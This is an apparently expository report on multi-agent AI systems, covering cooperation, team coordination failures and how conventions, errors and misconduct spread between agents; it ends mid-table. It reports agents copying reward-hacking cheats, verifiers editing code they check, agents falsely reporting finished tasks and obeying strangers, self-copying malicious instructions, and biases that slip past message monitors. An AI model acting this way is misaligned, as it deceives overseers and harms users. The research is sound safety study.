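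### Reasoning about similar agents

Whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself, as superrationality suggests, depends on how likely the copy is to make the same choice. In the computing-service example, if the copy makes the same choice with probability *p*, holding back earns an average of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) dollars, and flooding earns 200*p* + 400(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 0.75. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory it is, because an agent's own choice is evidence about what its copy will do. Under causal decision theory it is not, because the choice does not affect the copy, and flooding earns $100 more whatever the copy does.

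Language models do not seem to cooperate on this basis by themselves. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, recent models defected in match-ups that included copies of themselves. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents could not settle on a shared convention even after learning that their partner was an identical copy. Similarity can even hinder agents that need to do different things, because two copies that try to predict each other may both yield or both go ahead.

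Yuan and colleagues gave each copy a public role and had it work out a division of labour from the situation all the copies saw. In GovSim without communication, this raised the total gain to 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict one another. Similar reasoning helped because the copies also had roles to tell them apart. The test shows that copies can coordinate better, but it does not show that they will give up an individual advantage because they expect a copy to do the same.

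### Cooperative dispositions

Developers could also train agents to care about the common good. Hammond and colleagues report that simple learning programs cooperated more when researchers made them value future rewards more or dislike unequal results. They suggest changing the training data of larger models to make them less vengeful and less inclined to see every interaction as zero-sum. Mythos 5's many truces show that a language model can be good at making peace, but Anthropic does not say which part of the model's training was responsible.

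A disposition that comes from a prompt may be easy to reverse. In one test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law removing them from a fishery that could no longer feed everyone. With no added note, they accepted removal 34% of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

Even a stable disposition could disappear if it harms the agent's principal too much. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It also earned the fewest points, and simulated users stopped choosing it.

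## Why teams of agents with the same goal fail

Agents that share a goal gain nothing by betraying one another, but they can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as shared only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Two runners who both want the gold medal don't share a goal in this sense, because only one of them can win it. Two rowers in the same boat come much closer, since they win or lose together.

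Agents usually share a goal because a single principal has put them on the same job. The principal may need agents in different places at once, or want a spare in case one breaks down. Agents with different principals can also have nearly the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road would both lose far more from a crash than either could gain from risky overtaking.

### Conventions, credit and unfamiliar partners

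There are often several good ways to reach a shared goal, but agents can fail if they choose different ones. When an ambulance approaches, drivers can clear a path by all pulling over to the right or all pulling over to the left. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described each traffic scene to both copies, which then chose what to do. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without this training failed in 2. Testing either copy alone would have revealed no fault, because each had learned its own rule. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current model would probably know both rules, but it would still have to work out which one the other car was following.

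Agents can also learn to work together by trial and error, provided they can tell which actions helped. Hammond and colleagues call working this out the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as teams grow. Suppose every agent in a team picks one of two methods at random each round. The good method adds a point to the team's score, the bad one adds nothing, and each agent sees only the total. An agent with *m* teammates has to detect a one-point difference despite the random variation caused by its teammates' choices. It needs about 4*m* rounds for the difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. That is 4 rounds with one teammate and 400 with a hundred. A designer can speed up learning by rewarding each agent for the difference it made, but this requires estimating what the team would have scored without that agent.

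Agents that have never met have no shared history to learn from. If two of them need to use the same message format and each picks at random from ten, they have a one in ten chance of matching. If they can keep trying until they match, they need ten attempts on average. Two cars that must coordinate as they approach an ambulance get only one attempt. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination.

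Talking removes much of the difficulty. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. Because they all want the same result, none of them has a reason to lie or disobey. Where there is no time to talk, designers can fix a convention in advance, as traffic law does. It is harder for agents to notice that they need to agree on something, just as a driver who doesn't know that people elsewhere pull over to the other side won't think to ask which side to use.

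### Searching for flaws and building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on teams of language models that could communicate without limit. The teams' performance depended on how much the agents needed one another's work.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. When the agents ran on the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws. Independent agents running on the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

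These totals exaggerate the value of teamwork. The team used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 100,000 per flaw, while the independent agents used 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. Anthropic also confined the independent agents to the core code, while about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

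The team still benefited from being free to choose where to look. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an owner who wants to find as many as possible has reason to run both. The model also mattered a great deal, since a team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Agents that build a program together depend on one another much more than agents in this kind of search, where one that misses a flaw doesn't hold up the others. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy browser game. Agents submitted changes to a shared repository, and the group could then merge them into the game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of the changes, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these models submitted 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but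 settled few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

Later models merged most of their changes, but all except Sonnet 5 did so mainly by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over the files an agent worked on and weighted by the agent's share of each. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18. The median agent for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored very low. Dividing up the files prevents conflicts but leaves agents little chance to improve one another's code.

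Giving the agents fixed roles, or a chief executive to assign work, made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste, which better coordination would not fix.

### Whom to believe

Teammates also have to decide how far to trust one another's reports. In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, without seeing the routes itself. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might lie, but the scouts' knowledge overlapped, so a false report would sooner or later contradict an honest one. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An honest teammate with a faulty sensor would pose much the same problem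 as the lying scout.

Anthropic also tested whether groups could combine facts that their members held separately. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. For instance, all four agents might know the same three good points about Ana, while each also knows a different good point about Ben. Together they know four good points about Ben and three about Ana, but each agent starts out knowing three about Ana and only one about Ben.

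Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on other models managed only 17–36%, worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so discussion usually failed to overcome the misleading first impression. A single agent with all the facts scored nearly 100%, so the facts were easy to weigh. The groups did badly because no member started with all of them. Human groups have the same weakness: they tend to base decisions on what everyone already knows, and members either keep their own facts to themselves or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

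More suspicion would help an agent against the lying scout but hurt a group with hidden facts. An agent might give full weight to its own knowledge and to common knowledge, but only weight *w* to a claim from a single colleague. If its colleagues are honest and speak up, it credits Ben with 1 + 3*w* points against Ana's 3, and votes for Ben only if *w* is above 0.67. If instead Ana is the better candidate, the agent has no fact of its own, and a dishonest colleague invents five points for Ben, the agent credits Ben with 5*w* points against Ana's 3. It then resists the lie only if *w* is below 0.6, so no fixed level of trust works in both cases.

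A better agent could discount claims that other reports contradict, such as the scout's lies, and still accept claims that are new but unconfirmed, such as a hidden fact. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which suggests that models can improve at both tasks at once. However, a careful liar would lie only about things that nobody else can check. People handle this problem partly through institutions, which agents so far lack. In Anthropic's example, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

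### What failed runs have in common

Other researchers have read records of failed runs to find out what went wrong. The best-known result is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew it from runs of seven popular frameworks for building agent teams.

| Category | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying one's role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier parts of the conversation; not knowing when to stop |
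| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

More than 40% of the failures had to do with system design, about a third with misalignment between agents, and less than a quarter with checking. These proportions come from older models, and some of the failures, such as repeating a finished step, could also happen to an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues found that a better team structure could raise the success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points with the same model, although many failures remained.

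The agent teams behind MAST shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes other problems among agents that each keep a private memory. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but one may never discover that another could have done the job, or may find out only if it happens to word its request the right way. Agents with a partial view can also break a shared rule even when each follows its own rules. In an example in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), several service agents each give a customer a permitted credit, and the total exceeds the company's cap.

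Many teams include an agent that checks the others' work. In *TeamBench* (2026), which covers 13 models, these verifiers accepted many submissions that had failed. Teams succeeded about equally often whether software enforced their roles or they only received them as instructions, but verifiers without software restrictions tried to edit the code they were checking 3.6 times as often. Long projects cause further problems. In *AgentWorld* (2026), Shu, Zhang and colleagues put teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities in a simulated fantasy world and gave them tasks lasting at least 50 rounds. The best of four smaller or older models completed 52% of the tasks. Agents confused their roles and lost track of shared plans.

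In larger teams, agents can also end up waiting for one another to act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a related case in which each agent served a different user but all shared a limited computing budget. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took any action, compared with only 10% in teams of 16. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the users achieved 64%.

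Teams often failed even when one of their agents had the necessary information. Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic, where a team had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people it displaced. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed such a patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency by the end. Letting the agents message one another lowered Opus 5 teams' success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. The researchers also tried telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and make the booking before ending the call. These clearer instructions raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without them.

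### When extra agents help

Each additional agent adds labour but also requires more coordination. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours and can be divided perfectly, but each agent must spend an hour coordinating with every teammate. A team of *n* agents then needs 100/*n* + (*n* − 1) hours. Ten agents finish in 19 hours, but 50 need 51 hours, and 100 need 100 hours, as long as one agent working alone. If each agent could instead catch up by reading a shared record for one hour, 100 agents would finish in 2 hours.

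Whether a team does better than a single agent depends partly on how well the task divides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Sharing a fixed amount of computing left each team member with less for reasoning, and messages conveyed only part of what the sender knew. Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work.

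As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues also suggested using a team only if a single agent scores below about 45% on the task. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*x*, where *x* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when *x* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Stronger agents leave fewer mistakes for teammates to correct, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination.

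The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. But Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the figure of 0.236 loses statistical significance under a stricter correction. They tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. In each team, one agent spoke to the customer, another used the company's database and a third advised on policy. The teams had a limit on output based on what a single agent used. On average, they scored 28 points lower than single agents. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, they lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the teams at best matched single agents while producing 5.5 times as much output.

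The test is stronger evidence against this particular team than against teams in general, because a better design could remove the team's handicap. The planning agent could not see the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered its teammate to change records, about three quarters of the orders were not carried out exactly as written.

Other equal-budget comparisons also favour single agents. Yang and Shi cite an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), Lin tested six team designs on ten benchmarks and found that at most one beat a matched single agent. The other five trailed by 3 to 11 points. Adding more copies of one model can also lower performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), small models got steadily worse as the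 team grew, while larger ones improved up to a point and then declined sharply on reasoning tasks.

### Proofs and programs too large for one agent

Most of these comparisons used tasks that one agent can finish. The biggest team successes of 2026 were on much larger jobs, where the owner cared more about getting a result quickly than about the cost per step.

In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but proofs written for people skip steps that a computer needs. Dozens of Claude agents wrote out every step in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. People occasionally set priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics beyond the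 one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab research group (2026). Prove2Me maps each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on, so agents can see which unproved statements are ready to work on. It also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same file.

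Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the original and took a third as many output tokens. However, Anthropic gave the team a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first project. The agents also ran on a newer model, so the faster time does not show how much the extra agents contributed.

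Teams have also succeeded elsewhere. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The 100,000-line compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and can compile the core of the Linux operating system. Google (2026) reported that its agent teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

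Proofs suit teams because they divide into many parts with clear boundaries. Once an agent has proved a statement, others can use it without reading the proof. Lean can also check each part as soon as an agent finishes it, which matters more as a job grows. If a job has 1,000 parts that must all be right, and agents get each part right 99% of the time, the job succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, the agents need to redo only the ten or so faulty parts. A checker that misses half the errors raises the chance of success to only about 1 in 150, and the verifiers in TeamBench are closer to that checker than to Lean. The teams that built fantasy games also had a forum and a shared repository, but they had no automatic way to check whether a game was fun.

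## How conventions, errors and misconduct spread between agents

Agents that work together read one another's code, messages and notes. This spreads useful findings through a team, as it did in the proof projects, but it also spreads arbitrary habits, mistakes and ways of cheating.

### Agreeing on a word without a leader

Researchers study the spread of habits with the naming game. Two players each choose a word from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each then moves on to a new partner. Players earn no points for getting the whole group to agree.

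Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play this game, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. The agents chose from ten letters, won 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered only their last five games. Their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents settled on one letter about as quickly.

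Agents come to agree because they repeat choices that worked. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that becomes slightly more common by chance therefore matches more often, which makes it more common still.

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M rather than Q, even though individual agents chose M 50.8% of the time before their first game, which is not statistically different from chance. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against a Q and then Q against an M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, this had raised the overall share choosing M to 56%, and the usual feedback then amplified that lead until the whole group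 chose M. The effect was weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups settled on the favoured letter in 26 of 40 runs, a split that chance could plausibly produce. Still, the Llama result shows that a developer who tests one agent with an empty memory can miss a bias that decides what the whole group does.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has settled on a word, an agent that tries another one usually loses points, but a few agents that never give up can still change the convention. In a simple model, each ordinary agent says whichever word most of its last five partners used, while some committed agents always say a new word. If 15% of a large population is committed, an ordinary agent occasionally meets the new word three times in five games and switches for a while. The share of agents using the new word rises to about 20% and stops there. If 20% is committed,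 the agents that switch cause enough others to switch that everyone eventually uses the new word. The tipping point in this model is about 17%.

Actual language models were sometimes much easier to tip than this and sometimes much harder. Ashery and colleagues started groups with full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents committed to the other letter until the rest switched to it.

| Model | Committed share needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed share needed to overturn the other letter |
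|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |

The 0% means that groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. The 2% was a single agent among 48. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. These percentages don't predict how easily an attacker could change something like a team's security practices, because the models date from 2023 and 2024, each figure rests on ten runs or fewer, and the choice of letter has no consequences. But they show that no single percentage is safe for all models, or even for all conventions within one model.

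### When a behaviour grows and when it dies out

Many behaviours need no committed group, because one agent picks them up from another and passes them on. Whether such a behaviour grows depends on how many new adopters each adopter produces on average:

new adopters per adopter = agents reached × chance that each one copies

The behaviour tends to grow if the result is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same rule for infections.

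In a hypothetical example, an agent finds a shortcut, ten others see its work, and each copies the shortcut with a probability of 15%. Each adopter then produces 1.5 more on average, and after ten such steps about 170 agents have used the shortcut. If only six others see each agent's work, each adopter produces 0.9 more on average, and the expected total is just ten agents, however long the process runs. A warning that lowers the chance of copying from 15% to 9% has the same effect as cutting the audience from ten to six. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), something that is passed on with probability *p* tends to spread when each agent deals with more than 1/*p* others. At 15%, that means at least seven.

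How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how agents are linked. Suppose each agent has six neighbours, each neighbour copies a behaviour with a probability of 25%, and an agent that has declined once always declines. In a network with random links, an adopter has usually copied the behaviour from one of its neighbours, and the other five have not seen it. The adopter therefore produces an average of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 more adopters, and the behaviour can spread. On a grid where neighbours are also linked to one another, two of those five have already seen the behaviour. With at most three new neighbours, each adopter produces an average of no more than 0.75 more adopters, and the behaviour fades. Links between neighbours can instead help a behaviour spread if agents copy only what they have seen several times, because an agent is then more likely to see it from several neighbours.

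### Copying a teammate's cheat

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick it up from one another. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Its instructions forbade it to write code tailored to the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer.

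When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing one wrote their own versions instead of pasting the code.

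Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, only 4 of 68 cheated.

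An accepted cheat may spread because agents take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that no honest attempt had passed. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same code from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. The fact that most agents still copied it supports the second. A rejected cheat left in a shared file can still show agents how to pass. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one cheated anyway.

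Models differed greatly in how readily they copied a cheat. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which was among the most susceptible. A single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one experiment, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

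The habit also carried over to other work. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes; the figures were then 39% and 32%.

### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid studied spread on a larger scale in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that submitted honest code. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30%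 three rounds later.

The planted cheater can't explain all of this. It had six neighbours, but 11% of the 191 ordinary agents in a network is about 21, so most of the early cheats arose elsewhere. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted some of them. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none that saw an empty file. None of the 3,055 agents given the second problem cheated, although their networks also had a planted cheater, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect the problem an agent had and not only its neighbours. Vaid's experiments that changed a single label or sentence are better evidence of cause and effect.

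Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones. The simple model predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In small teams whose file contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 of 80 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without. But once the file showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, so that a warning can reach the team first.

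### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", ideas that spread because they contain instructions to pass them on, whereas a cheat spreads because it helps the agent that copies it. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over people. To find persuasive wording, they had a language model rewrite the messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if its own memory file contained advocacy for the cause at the end.

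Harmless causes spread among agents on every model tested except one that rarely saved anything to memory. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale welfare and began designing software to translate whale calls. Support for AI supremacy spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. The damage was usually limited. Agents went as far as probing the network around them in only one of 20 runs with Gemini. Few agents adopted a cause if the first agent could contact only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest.

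Ideas also changed as agents passed them on in their own words. In longer chains, where each agent met the next only briefly, a message about American dominance turned into one about the operating system the agents ran on. Another message argued for AI rights and invited agents to join a chain of minds, but only the invitation remained. These diluted messages spread just as well as the originals, so an idea may spread fast but no longer serve the purpose of whoever released it.

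### Errors in retelling

Facts are lost in the same way. In an older test described by Hammond and colleagues, language models rewrote a text eight times in a row, and the share of correct answers to questions about it fell from 96% to under 60%. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the surviving facts, which a reader comparing two consecutive versions might barely notice. At that rate, about 30% of the answers would still be correct after 20 rewrites. Current models probably lose less per rewrite, but any loss still compounds.

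An agent at the end of a chain of summaries has no sign that anything is missing, because each version reads fluently. Passing along the original document with every summary would stop errors from accumulating, since each agent could work from the source. However, the agents would have more to read, which the summaries were meant to avoid.

### Malicious instructions that copy themselves

A message that agents copy exactly isn't diluted as it spreads, and attackers can exploit this. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, much like a computer virus. An attacker would need to reach only one agent, perhaps through a web page it reads.

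Papadopoulos and colleagues tested instructions of this kind in chains of agents that forget their conversations between sessions and keep only their files. The instructions told agents to do something unwanted, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and to pass the message on unchanged. The most successful versions spread at a nearly constant rate from one agent to the next. Agents that saved the message in their standing-instructions file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Most agents saved it in the standing-instructions file, so the average was about 50%. At that rate, the number of infected agents could grow if each agent dealt with more than two others. Designers can reduce this risk by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

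The attack was also easy to stop. Adding one paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even without the warning. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so more capable models are not necessarily safer. Agents with work to do were less likely to pass a message on, mostly because they got distracted and forgot about it.

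A warning worked much better here than in Vaid's experiments, where every agent's instructions already prohibited the cheat. This is probably because a self-spreading message pulls an agent away from its task, so an agent that keeps to its assigned goal will resist it, whereas a cheat appears to complete the task. Anderson also suggests that the ideas that would arise and spread in real swarms may be hard to simulate, in which case laboratory results could understate the risk. Real cases are hard to interpret too. In the OpenAI incident, agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but Anderson points out that they probably found one another because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

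### Hidden associations

A filter that looks for messages promoting a cause or telling agents to copy something would not catch a bias carried by apparently meaningless text. Language models have accidental associations. For example, telling a model to favour a certain number can make it more likely to name a certain animal. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a bias can pass from one agent to another. They told the first of six agents to love the number 613, which their model associated with lions, and to share that love with the next agent. The agents passed the number down the chain, and the researchers then asked each one for its favourite animal. They discarded the rare conversations between agents that mentioned a lion.

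Talking about any number changed the answers, so the fair baseline is random numbers. Ten numbers associated with lions made the first agent, on average, about 20 times as likely to name a lion as random numbers did. By the sixth agent, the factor had fallen to about 2. The bias was still statistically detectable in the sixth agent for three of the ten animals.

The effect on truthfulness, a safety-relevant measure, was tiny. In a three-agent chain, the researchers compared numbers associated with true answers and numbers associated with common misconceptions. Accuracy on a truthfulness test differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, whichever kind of number the agents discussed. The main experiments used a small model from 2024, and because each model has its own associations, a team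 of different models would probably not pass the bias along. The study is mainly a warning about monitoring, because neither searching messages for suspicious content nor rewording them would reliably remove a bias of this kind.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, accounts on the site were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post directly through an agent's account. The posts therefore may not show culture spreading among machines, although many observers interpreted them that way.

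In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate what agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from its owner at odd moments make the timing irregular. To measure this irregularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. For example, an average gap of four hours with a standard deviation of one hour gives a score of 0.25. Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

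Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li traced six of the site's most famous phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. A 44-hour shutdown later forced owners to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, though it mainly shows that these owners were paying attention.

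The 54.8% figure is less certain than it looks, because software can also post irregularly. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of its data. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, but their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one, which no person could keep up by hand. Automated posting doesn't prove independence either, since Li found that four coordinated accounts had written 32% of all comments. Even an agent that posts on schedule follows a personality and rules that its owner wrote. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) therefore describes the site's agents as "closer to directed personas than independent actors". The evidence can't establish an exact human share, but it doesn't support the claim that the agents developed their famous beliefs by themselves.

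10a Labs classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and found 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labeled manipulative, a category the researchers say may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful commands, made up 1.48% of all posts (3,378). They often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, where a working agent might look for advice. The study counted posts, not agents that obeyed them, so it doesn't show how often the attempts worked.

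Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading messages on Moltbook and found several attempts, none very successful. Their own messages also failed on a copy of the site, where agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts weakened the attack. The messages spread moderately there only when combined with a conventional computer virus. Ideas that depended on conversation would also rarely have reached a second agent on Moltbook, because more than 93% of comments received no reply, according to an earlier analysis that Li cites.

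### Two weeks in a shared laboratory

In February 2026, a smaller study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, gave a closer view of what agents did. The team connected six OpenClaw agents to chat servers, email accounts and their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

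The study describes eleven cases, including agents that obeyed strangers, leaked private information and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting the message, so with the requester's approval it reset its owner's email set-up and lost access to its own mail. The researchers also saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another.

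These agents had far more freedom than OpenClaw's developers recommend, and the researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows which failures can happen, but not how often they do. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

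## How selection shapes populations of AI agents

Selection pressures, one of the seven risk factors listed by Hammond and colleagues, are anything that gives some agents or behaviours a better chance of surviving than others. For example, a habit that spreads through a team of agents disappears if the operator deletes the team when the job is done, but survives if someone keeps the agents, copies their notes or trains the next model on their work.

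### Four levels of selection

Selection requires variation between types, a way to pass on traits, and differences in fitness, the biologists' term for how well a type does. Populations of AI agents meet these conditions at four levels.

| Level | What varies | What carries over | What counts as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
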